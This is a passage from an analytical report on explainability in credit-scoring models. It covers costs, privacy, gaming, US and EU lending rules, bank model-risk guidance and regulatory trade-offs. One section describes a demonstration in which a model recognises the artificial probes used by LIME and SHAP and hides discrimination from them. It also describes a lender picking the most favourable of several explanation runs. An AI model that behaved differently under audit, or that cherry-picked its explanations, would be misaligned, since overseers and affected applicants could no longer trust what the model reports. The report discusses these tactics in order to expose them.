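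Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) expect explanations to be expensive to design because one solution rarely fits every use and country. They make this point in *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, a short version of the paper that lists seven costs. Staff have to decide which reasons to show, how much detail to include and what to record. Someone must then check that the explanations match the model, and check again whenever the model changes.

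Answering applicants' questions may cost more than the computing. Suppose the lender refuses 300,000 of its million monthly applicants, 1% of those refused ask for more detail, and each query takes 20 minutes to answer. The queries would take 1,000 hours a month, which at £25 an hour would cost £25,000, about nine times the assumed computing bill.

Design and checking are also a greater burden for small firms, as *Accountability of AI Under the Law* warns. If this work costs £120,000 a year, the large lender pays a penny per decision, but a lender with 12,000 applications a year pays £10. These amounts are invented, because neither *Accountability of AI Under the Law* nor Beaudouin and colleagues price any of the tasks they list.

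### Privacy, copying and gaming

An explanation can reveal facts about the people in the training data, most clearly when it refers to past cases. If a lender tells an applicant that the three previous borrowers who took out farm loans in her village all defaulted, she may know who they are. Explanations that use averages over thousands of borrowers are much safer.

Checking a model for discrimination creates another privacy problem. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* points out that a model can reconstruct characteristics such as age or gender from shopping or health records. The model's owner can test for this only by collecting the information the model is not supposed to use. The paper therefore recommends rules that stop staff from using this information for anything else.

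Explanations also make a model easier to copy. Thackshanaramana gives the Shapley value of an input in a weighted sum as

weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Explaining every decision can make a model easier for a rival to copy. Suppose a lender's explanations compare each applicant with the average, and card use takes 30 points off the score of an applicant who uses 80% of her credit limit and 10 points off the score of one who uses 60%. A rival can work out that each extra percentage point lowers the score by one point and that the average applicant uses 50%. If the model is a weighted sum, the explanations list every input and the two applicants differ on all of them, these two explained scores are enough to copy the whole model. Without explanations, a rival would need 36 scores to copy a weighted sum with 35 inputs. A black-box model takes many more queries to copy, and a notice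 that gives only the main reasons reveals less.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* sees less risk to trade secrets. It argues that an explanation need not reveal a model's inner workings, because an examiner can change one fact, such as race, and see whether the output changes. This argument is convincing for a single disputed decision, but less so for a lender that explains a million decisions a month, since a rival could collect many of the explanations and train a model on them.

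Gaming means changing an input to get a better score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. Beaudouin and colleagues note that an EU regulation requires online platforms to describe the main factors behind their rankings, but aims to avoid giving details that would let people manipulate the rankings in bad faith.

Some applicants who respond to an explanation are improving their finances rather than gaming the model. An applicant who permanently pays off a card has less debt and may well be a safer borrower, so both she and the lender gain. An applicant who moves the balance to a relative's card for a week is as risky as before. The lender can reduce gaming without hiding its reasons by basing the model on average card use over a year, so that a week at zero lowers the figure only from 80% to about 78.5%. The attribution can't distinguish improvement from gaming, because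 it shows only what the model uses and the distinction depends on what causes default.

### Misleading explanations

A dishonest lender can use explanations to hide what its model does. Ballegeer and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration by Slack and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal that a model discriminated against female applicants. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model detects these cases and applies a harmless rule to them, but discriminates on real applications.

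A lender can mislead people without tampering with the model. If explanation methods give different results, and so do repeated runs of the same method, the lender can produce ten explanations and send the one that looks best. The applicant would have no way to notice, because every number in it would be a genuine output of a standard tool.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. If a lender had to fix its method, background data and number of runs in advance, it would have less freedom to choose a convenient answer. These rules would not stop a model that detects artificial cases. To catch such a model, an examiner would have to compare its decisions on real applications, which requires access to the lender's records and more staff time on both sides.

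## What must a lender be able to explain?

A lender needs a model that ranks applicants well enough to make money. It also has to satisfy its validators, who test a model before the business may use it, and in the United States it must give reasons to the people it refuses. Both tasks are fairly easy with a short scorecard and harder with a thousand-tree ensemble. The lender therefore has to know how much more the ensemble would earn, and whether anyone could use it to write an accurate refusal letter.

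### What a readable model cost in one portfolio

Most comparisons report only AUC, but in 2023 researchers estimated the cost of interpretability in money. Their data came from a large trade credit insurer, which pays its clients when their customers don't pay their bills. The borrowers were European companies with assets of more than €1 million. The researchers trained their models on 76,089 one-year credit exposures from 2019, plus 1,346 earlier defaults because defaults are rare. They tested the models on 44,000 to 61,000 exposures in each of the next three years. Each model used 35 inputs, mostly from company accounts.

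They compared twelve models. The six black boxes were a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, a support vector machine and a neural network. The six interpretable models were four older methods, including logistic regression and naive Bayes, and two GAMs. The GAMs were the EBM and GAMI-Net, which learns its curves with neural networks. The researchers left out the terms for pairs of inputs.

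Before looking at profits, the study applied tests that the European Central Bank sets for banks' own credit models. One requires a model to sort borrowers who haven't defaulted into at least seven risk grades. The random forest produced only four, and naive Bayes and the support vector machine produced five each, so the study excluded all three. The remaining models predicted enough defaults for the whole portfolio in every year. Within individual grades, the EBM and XGBoost were among the most reliable, and logistic regression was among the least. The simplest models therefore had no advantage in these tests, although a validator would find them easier to read.

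The researchers then simulated lending €100 to every company with a good enough grade. The interest rate had four parts: 3.25% for the risk-free rate, 0.75% for funding, 0.50% for profit, and a risk premium equal to the model's predicted chance of default. If the company repaid, the lender kept the profit and the risk premium. If it defaulted, the lender lost 45% of everything owed. On a loan to a company with a predicted risk of 1%, the lender would earn €1.50 or lose about €47.50, so one default cancels the profit on about 32 good loans.

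The neural network earned the highest return, about 15 to 20 basis points a year more than the two GAMs, which were the best interpretable models. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so on €100 million of loans the difference is €150,000 to €200,000 a year. A lender restricted to older methods such as logistic regression would have given up around 25 to 30 basis points.

The gap in returns between the models widened as the simulated lender took more risk. When it accepted only the safer grades, up to grade 5, GAMI-Net did best and the models' returns were close together. The neural network led once the lender accepted grade 6 and above. Any model can probably recognise the safest companies easily, so the choice of model matters more for the doubtful ones.

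The whole profit gap comes from the neural network. Without it, the cost of interpretability falls to zero, because the GAMs earned at least as much as the boosted trees. A lender that chose its black box by AUC would have missed the neural network, whose AUC was among the worst. It would have picked XGBoost, which had the highest AUC in all three years (the EBM was close behind), and earned no more than with a GAM. The lender would have had to compare profits directly to find the more profitable model.

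The simulation may also overstate how well some models perform. Each model set its own prices, and every borrower accepted them. The researchers capped the risk premium at a standard scale, but below the cap, a model that overestimated risk charged more and earned more. In a real market, some of those borrowers would go to a competitor, so the neural network's lead could come partly from higher prices instead of better lending decisions. The evidence also comes from a single dataset of companies, and the test years overlap with the pandemic.

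The researchers forced ten of the GAM's curves to move in only one direction, which helps a lender explain refusals. For instance, higher retained earnings could never raise the predicted risk. Without this constraint, a few unusual defaults in the training data can put a bump in a curve, and the lender might have to tell a company that its low debt counted against it. The constraint did not reduce AUC or return.

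### Why AUC and profit can disagree

The researchers found no positive correlation between a model's AUC and its return. An invented example shows how this can happen. Eight companies apply for loans, and two will default. The lender approves the four that look safest. As above, each approved loan earns €1.50 if the company repays it and loses €47.50 if the company defaults.

| | Approved, safest first | Refused, safest first | AUC | Result |
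|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | repays, repays, repays, defaults | repays, repays, repays, defaults | 0.75 | −€43 |
| Model B | repays, repays, repays, repays | defaults, defaults, repays, repays | 0.67 | +€6 |

Model A has the higher AUC because it ranks one defaulter last, below three companies that would have repaid. This doesn't help the lender, which would refuse all four anyway. AUC gives every pair of borrowers equal weight, but the lender's profit depends on which side of the cut-off each borrower falls.

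AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Halving every predicted risk leaves the order of the applicants and the AUC unchanged, but the lender then charges too little. Under the simulation's rules, a €100 loan with a true default risk of 2% earns about €1.49 on average at the right price. If the model predicts a risk of 1%, the same loan earns about €0.52.

Differences in loan size can make the two measures diverge further. For example, the cost-sensitive trees that Ballegeer and colleagues tested had a lower AUC than ordinary trees but slightly higher savings. Loan size can't explain the result here, because every simulated loan was for €100.

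### Newer comparisons on loan applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network had an AUC of 0.792.

That is a large gap for credit scoring, but it is between the network and a plain regression. A good GAM might have closed part of it, as the GAMs did in the trade credit data.

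The regression's probabilities also look poor. Alcarva reports a Brier score of 0.162, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. A model that gave every applicant a risk of 15.2% would score 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129, assuming the test cases defaulted at the same rate. The regression was useful for ranking applicants, but a lender would need to correct its probabilities before using them to set prices.

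Alcarva also measured how the models treated a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group, by dividing the group's approval rate by that of other applicants. The ratio was 0.58 for the neural network and 0.67 for the regression, even though the regression didn't use any sensitive characteristics. So a readable model can still produce very unequal results. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that its output reveals little about group membership, raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, both better than the plain regression's.

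Readable models did better in Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. Their data came from Lending Club, an American company that arranged loans between individuals. Their method has four steps:

1. Train XGBoost on all of the inputs, about 87 of them.
2. Use SHAP to rank the inputs by importance.
3. Train an interpretable model on only the top ten.
4. Have experts check the inputs for overlaps and interactions, and adjust the model.

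They tried two interpretable models. The first was an explainable boosting machine (EBM). The second used decision trees with only one or two questions each to create new yes/no columns, such as "income below a threshold and debt above one", and then fitted a logistic regression to all the columns. They report performance comparable to XGBoost with 88.5% fewer inputs.

This is a sensible use of SHAP because the lender doesn't need SHAP's scores to be faithful. If SHAP picks a poor set of inputs, the lender will see the final model do badly on held-back loans. Refusal letters also become simpler, since staff have only ten possible reasons to word and check.

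Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier research in which machine learning reduced banks' capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. This saving could be worth more to a bank than the loan losses a better model avoids, but the bank gets it only if its supervisor approves the model.

For consumer loans, readable models matched boosted trees on the Lending Club data and on the FICO data that Rudin and colleagues used, but a plain regression fell well behind on data from southern Europe. Because the results differ this much, a lender would have to run its own comparison, including at least one modern GAM.

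### The duty to give specific reasons

In the United States, a lender's duty to explain a refusal comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the detailed rules under it. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

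The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. "You scored 555 and needed 600" is therefore not enough on its own.

The official commentary on Regulation B adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
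- The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it would look strange. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the letter must mention it.
- No particular number of reasons is compulsory, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".

The law therefore requires lenders to give accurate reasons but little detail. The refused applicant is entitled to learn that card use was a principal reason, but not how many points she lost for it or what balance would have been low enough. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relies on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score from the report, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

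Neither law requires an interpretable model, but a lender that uses a black-box model needs a way to find out which factors mattered. If that method identifies the wrong factors, the letter will be inaccurate.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, addressed this problem in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them. The CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender relying on them must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some black-box models.

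The sample letters in Regulation B contain a checklist of common reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item if it wasn't the real reason. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be wrong. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business or goods.

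The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025, so lenders can no longer treat the circulars as the agency's current position.

Most of the duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted existing law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complicated models. The rule against ticking the nearest item is also in Regulation B's appendix, which the withdrawal did not affect. The clearest loss is the CFPB's guidance on how much detail a lender must give about unusual data such as shopping habits. Federal enforcement may also be less likely, but a refused applicant can still sue for any losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

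### Finding the main reasons for the refused loan

Lenders usually turn a score into a letter using reason codes, which are standard phrases attached to the inputs. The software measures how far the applicant fell short on each input and prints the phrases for the largest shortfalls. Which phrases it prints depends on what it compares the applicant with.

Under the commentary, the lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for people whose total was at or just above the passing score. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

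Suppose the average applicant to the first lender earns 40 points for card use, 70 for payment history, 45 for income and 20 for time at address, a total of 625 with the base of 450. Suppose also that people who only just passed average 40, 50, 43 and 22, a total of 605. The refused applicant's shortfalls are then as follows:

| Item | Her points | Below the maximum | Below the average applicant | Below those who just passed |
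|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 15 | **55** | 25 | **25** |
| Payment history | 30 | 50 | **40** | 20 |
| Income | 40 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Time at address | 20 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Card use is the top reason when the lender measures from the maximum score, but payment history is when the lender compares her with the average applicant. The order changes because most applicants have nearly full marks for payment history, while few come close to the maximum for card use. The two comparisons in the commentary also give different results, because people who only just passed tend to have flawed payment histories too, so hers stands out less among them.

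Measuring from the maximum is not one of the two methods in the commentary, so a lender that uses it would have to show that the results are substantially similar. For this applicant, whether they are similar depends on how many reasons the letter gives. All three methods name card use and payment history if the letter gives two reasons, but they disagree if it gives only one. If it gives four, measuring from the maximum adds time at address, on which she did exactly as well as the average applicant.

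As with SHAP, a lender should choose one method in advance, so that it can't pick the most convenient reasons for each letter.

### Reasons from a black box

The second lender's ensemble has no points for each item, so neither method in the commentary applies directly. SHAP is an obvious substitute. For a scorecard, an applicant's SHAP scores are exactly the differences between her points on each item and the average points in the background data. Using all applicants as the background therefore reproduces one of the accepted methods, and using people who just passed reproduces the other. SHAP extends the same idea to an ensemble, whose inputs interact. A lender could reasonably argue that the results are substantially similar to those of the accepted methods, but the commentary doesn't mention SHAP or settle the question.

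The choice of SHAP variant can also make a letter inaccurate. In Sarpong and Commey's example, one variant can give home value a large score even though the model does not use it. A letter that listed home value as a reason would break the rule that reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored. A lender is safer with the variant that gives unused inputs a score of zero.

Random sampling in SHAP can also change the reasons a lender gives. Hwang and colleagues found an applicant whose top three reasons were completely different in two runs on the same model. The lender could hardly claim that both lists were the principal reasons for the refusal. The exact method for tree ensembles removes this randomness for a given background sample, so lenders have a practical reason to prefer boosted trees to a neural network. For the trade credit insurer's portfolio, though, that choice would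 have meant giving up the most profitable model.

### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado has added its own duties in a law signed on 14 May 2026, which replaces the state's broader AI act of 2024. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers software that processes personal data to help decide matters such as loans, jobs, housing and insurance. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it.

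The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a lender to tell people in advance that it uses such software. If the software materially influences a refusal, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

The refused person can have incorrect data corrected and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can't demand a correction to a score or prediction. The lender would have to correct our applicant's card balance if it was wrong, but she isn't entitled to a different score just because she thinks 555 is unfair.

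A lender can send a single letter if its federal refusal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. An ordinary notice that lists "card use" and "payment history" would not meet them, because it leaves out the software's role and the applicant's rights under state law. The lender could cover both by adding a short statement and instructions to the letter.

The statute doesn't explicitly require a list of reasons, but the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required lenders to give the principal reasons in specific terms. As under Regulation B, a lender could cite "credit score and length of employment" but not "internal standards". If a score was a principal reason, the lender also had to disclose it and identify the personal data behind it. In one example, a landlord who doubles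 a tenant's deposit has to tell her that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage.

The draft also covered inferences. If an employer's software rejected someone because it inferred her socioeconomic status from her job history and location, the employer had to say so. This requirement is easy to apply to a model with a labelled "status" score, but much harder to apply to a neural network, which may combine the same facts in signals that nobody has named.

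The department revised its August draft in October and then adopted final rules, so the August wording may not match what lenders must now do. PYMNTS reports in *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) that the final rules cover decisions about existing loans as well as new ones, and set out when a company can refuse a request for human review.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. A lender may withhold trade secrets and information whose disclosure would compromise legally required fraud prevention, but if it withholds a trade secret, it must tell the applicant that it has withheld something.

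Businesses have objected to the cost and the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the October draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules came out. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that this promise wasn't binding. He also complained that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. The Chamber has an interest in weaker rules, but an estimate would have been useful, particularly for small lenders.

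## What do bank supervisors and other regulators need to see?

A refusal letter that names card use and payment history may give one applicant all that the law requires, but it is nearly useless to a bank supervisor. Supervisors worry that a model will misjudge a whole group of borrowers, and that the bank will find out only when those borrowers stop paying. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between the customer, who needs a local explanation of her own score, and the supervisor, who needs a global explanation that can expose patterns across many decisions.

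A bank can check its model's predictions against what happened, but that takes time. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% risk of defaulting within a year, so the bank expects about 100 defaults. If 150 default, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation unless a shock such as a recession hit them all at once. The bank can then conclude that the model is too optimistic, but only a year after making the loans. If all of its data come from good years, the comparison also can't show how the model would do in a bad one. Someone who can see what the model relies on might spot the weakness earlier.

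### The US guidance of April 2026

From 2011, American banks based their checks on models on SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

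The amount of checking depends on a model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weakness of its data. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A thousand-tree ensemble that decides every loan is high on both, so its owner should expect to do far more work than the owner of a simple model with a minor role.

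The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex quantitative method" based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple arithmetic. The loan scorecard is a borderline case, because adding up its points is simple arithmetic but a bank would normally use statistics to set them. If a bank could justify excluding its scorecard, it would spend less on validation, an advantage of readable models that accuracy benchmarks don't measure.

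Validation has three parts under SR 26-2:

- **Conceptual soundness** covers the design of the model, including its assumptions and choice of data.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with results, as in the example of the 2,000 borrowers.
- **Ongoing monitoring** looks for signs that the model is getting worse as customers, products or markets change.

The first part is hardest to carry out for black-box models. A validator can check whether each weight in a regression makes economic sense, but a tree ensemble has no comparable theory to examine. The agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in such cases. Interpretability measures could include SHAP scores averaged over many applicants. For benchmarking, a validator might fit an explainable boosting machine to the same loans and look at the applicants on whom the two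 models disagree most. If the ensemble predicts much lower risks for self-employed people than the boosting machine does, the validator can investigate that group first. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because both learned from the same data and may both be wrong where it has gaps.

SR 26-2 keeps the requirement for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Orrick notes that the agencies now put less emphasis on separating validators from developers in the organisation chart and more on how rigorous the review is. This flexibility is riskier for a black box than for a scorecard. An experienced loan officer can challenge the points a scorecard gives for time at address, but the few people who can challenge a neural network may well be the ones who built it.

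The guidance isn't enforceable in itself. The Federal Reserve says that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote lets the agencies still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor control of models. A supervisor therefore can't criticize a bank merely for skipping interpretability measures, but can intervene if a model that nobody understood leads to reckless lending.

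The agencies also withdrew some more specific instructions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and a 2021 handbook booklet. The booklet told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating the risk of their models, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). SR 26-2 mentions interpretability measures only as one option.

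### The OCC's framework for newer systems

SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. On 4 November 2026, the OCC addressed both with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the agency uses "super intelligence" to mean what it previously called artificial intelligence, not AI that exceeds human ability.

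The OCC's (2026) framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a system could do, not to how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Explainability has a small role. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists it as one of nine factors that a bank might consider when classifying a system's risk. Another is whether a decision is reversible. The OCC also recognises that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or to notice that a system is breaking a rule.

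The OCC's framework creates no new duties. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month, saying the OCC ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. US law already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, so the first demand adds less than it seems to. Independent audits would add more, because auditors could check whether the reasons given are accurate,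 which applicants cannot do themselves.

Better Markets also argues that the OCC leaves out the basic principle that a bank's board is ultimately responsible for its risks, and that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary partly supports the second point. Banks need not define a separate "risk appetite" (the amount of risk they are willing to take) for AI, yet the part on governance suggests that the board may establish one. These statements don't strictly conflict, but a bank could reasonably wonder whether the examiner prefers a separate risk appetite for AI.

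The calculations inside large language models can't be fully explained. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to focus on decisions instead. A simple way to test a decision is to resubmit the application with one fact changed.

### Capital models and the AI Act in Europe

European supervisors have more power over the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that must fund part of a bank's lending, and it absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank can use its own estimates of default risk in this calculation if its supervisor gives permission. Lower estimates mean less capital, so the bank benefits from an optimistic model, and the supervisor has good reason to want to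 understand the model before approving it.

The international banking rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, and the EU writes them into its own law. The committee warned in 2001 that a "black box" that bank staff don't understand gives no confidence in its ratings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite Dutch supervisors on the requirement that a model's results be "plausible and intuitive". A machine-learning model might fail this test because its results are surprising, even if they are more accurate. For example, a model might find that people who apply for loans late at night default more often. A supervisor could mistake this pattern for an accident of the data even if it is real.

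CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, concludes that strict application of such rules effectively prohibits the most advanced models. The rules do not ban machine learning entirely, since the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate its capital for credit risk, and some authorities now accept that other banks may do the same.

The trade credit study gives some idea of what the rules cost. A lender choosing among GAMs could have met the requirement without losing performance by using the one-directional curves. But a supervisor who rejected the neural network as unintuitive would have kept the lender from using the most profitable model, if the simulated profits were accurate.

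The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer, to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output properly, and must come with instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and limitations. Bauer and colleagues compare these instructions to a manual. They note that the duties mostly govern relations between developers, users and authorities, while Article 86 deals with the people affected.

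Unlike SR 26-2, these articles are binding law, but they don't require an interpretable model. A lender could use a model made of a thousand decision trees if the documentation was complete and its staff could interpret the scores. Such a black box would need more testing and paperwork than an interpretable model, and a small lender that buys its model would depend on the seller for much of both.

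### When nobody can fully explain the model

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues work at or with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They compared guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States (SR 11-7 and the 2021 booklet) and found that few documents mention explainability by name. Most imply it, for instance by requiring directors to understand a model or validators to judge whether its design is sound. The rules are also awkwardly circular, because an opaque model used for something important gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter demands for an understanding that its opacity prevents.

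Models are harder for firms to understand when they come from other companies. In a British survey, half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. The Emirati central bank treats a purchased model as unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it. SR 11-7 was more lenient, letting banks rely more on benchmarking and on tests of how the output responds to changed inputs.

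Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME don't solve the problem, partly because there is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They suggest that regulators may have to accept less explainability in exchange for better performance, provided the bank has adequate safeguards. The requirements would depend on how a model is used, so an internal chatbot would need less explaining than a model that decides loan applications.

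For capital calculations, they propose two limits. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk or loan, or they could set an output floor, which is a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates. Suppose the standard formula requires €80 million of capital, a bank's neural network calculates €40 million, and the floor is 70% of the standard amount. The bank must then hold €56 million. The floor limits the damage if the network is badly wrong, even if nobody understands why. But if the network is right, the bank holds €16 million more than it needs, which reduces its incentive to build a better model. A floor also doesn't help an applicant whom the network wrongly refuses, because it applies only to the bank's total capital requirement.

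Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also describe options that the international association of insurance supervisors set out in 2025. An insurer could:

- keep the traditional model in charge and use the complex one only to challenge or fine-tune it
- deploy a complex model only together with tools such as SHAP, while recognising their limits
- choose a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools are too weak
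- design the system to stop safely or hand over to a person when conditions are unfamiliar

The first option looks the most useful for a lender that can't explain its best model. If its scorecard approves a group of borrowers whom the neural network rates as risky, staff can investigate the group and perhaps add an item to the scorecard. The lender gets part of the network's accuracy, and every decision still comes from a model that people can read.

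### Banning complex models or asking better questions

A regulator who can't follow a lender's model could insist on a simple one, or could allow the complex model and check a summary of it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out when each policy is better. Their argument rests on a conflict of aims. The lender wants accurate predictions on average, while the regulator may care more about losses in a recession or about unequal treatment of different groups. The main assumptions are:

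1. The lender minimises its average squared prediction error.
2. The regulator sees only a linear regression that summarises the model's predictions using a few inputs, and can dictate the weights in that regression.
3. The regulator has an ideal model in mind and judges any other by its average squared distance from it.
4. The regulator knows as much about the borrowers as the lender does.

The lender then follows the regulator's instructions for the summary and does as it likes with everything the summary misses:

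final model = summary set by the regulator + remainder chosen by the lender

Let R be the regulator's ideal model and L the lender's. If both care about the same population of borrowers, the regulator's loss under each policy is

- simple models only: the average squared part of R that the summary misses
- complex models with a checked summary: the average squared part of R − L that the summary misses

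A ban on complex models is therefore better only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to summarise than the disagreement between the two sides. This can happen when the disagreement is very large or when simple models lose little accuracy.

The choice of summary matters just as much, as an example adapted from the paper, with invented numbers, shows. A lender predicts default from whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a home-equity credit line (borrowing secured on a house). Half of applicants have a past default, half have a credit line, and the two are unrelated. A credit line is a sign of lower risk in normal times but of higher risk in a recession, and the regulator wants predictions that hold in a recession. For simplicity, suppose the regulator can follow only one input.

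| Applicant has | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Simple model using past default | Complex model, past default checked | Complex model, credit line checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Credit line only | 4% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 12% |
| Past default only | 16% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| Both | 14% | 22% | 20% | 19% | 22% |

The simple model is always 2 points from the regulator's ideal. Checking how the complex model uses past defaults leaves a larger gap of 3 points, because the lender still treats the credit line as a good sign. Checking the credit line instead gives the regulator the model it wants. A general-purpose explanation would point to past defaults, because they move the lender's predictions by ten points and the credit line moves them by only two. But the regulator and the lender already agree on how past defaults should count, so that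 is the wrong input to check.

Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on credit bureau records. They trained boosted trees on more than 200,000 borrowers with over 500 inputs each, and summarised the model with a few of those inputs. One test concerned the gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants:

| Policy | Approval gap |
|---|---|
| Complex model, no restriction | 4.5 points |
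| Very simple model | 3.5 points |
| Complex model, general summary checked | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, targeted summary checked | Close to zero |

The very simple model also predicted default considerably worse, while the restricted complex models remained good predictors. In the second test, where the regulator was concerned about a bad economy, complex models with checks again did better than simple ones.

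This is a strong argument against requiring very simple models, but a weaker one against requiring interpretable models in general, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few inputs and a modern GAM would probably have lost less accuracy. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows a lot. A targeted summary works if the regulator already knows where its aims conflict with the lender's, but it can miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A validator reading a GAM's curves might notice such a problem by chance.

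Regulators must also want to look for a problem. According to the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025), the agency has told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The approval gap in the first test measures disparate impact. Recession losses are still a central concern of bank supervision, but a supervisor needs records of how borrowers behaved in an earlier downturn to know that a credit line can turn from a good sign into a bad one.

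## What do clinicians need from an explanation?

Hospital records, like loan records, can make a warning sign look like a good sign. The best-known example comes from the mid-1990s, when a large American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because of what a more readable model had learned about asthma.

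### The pneumonia model

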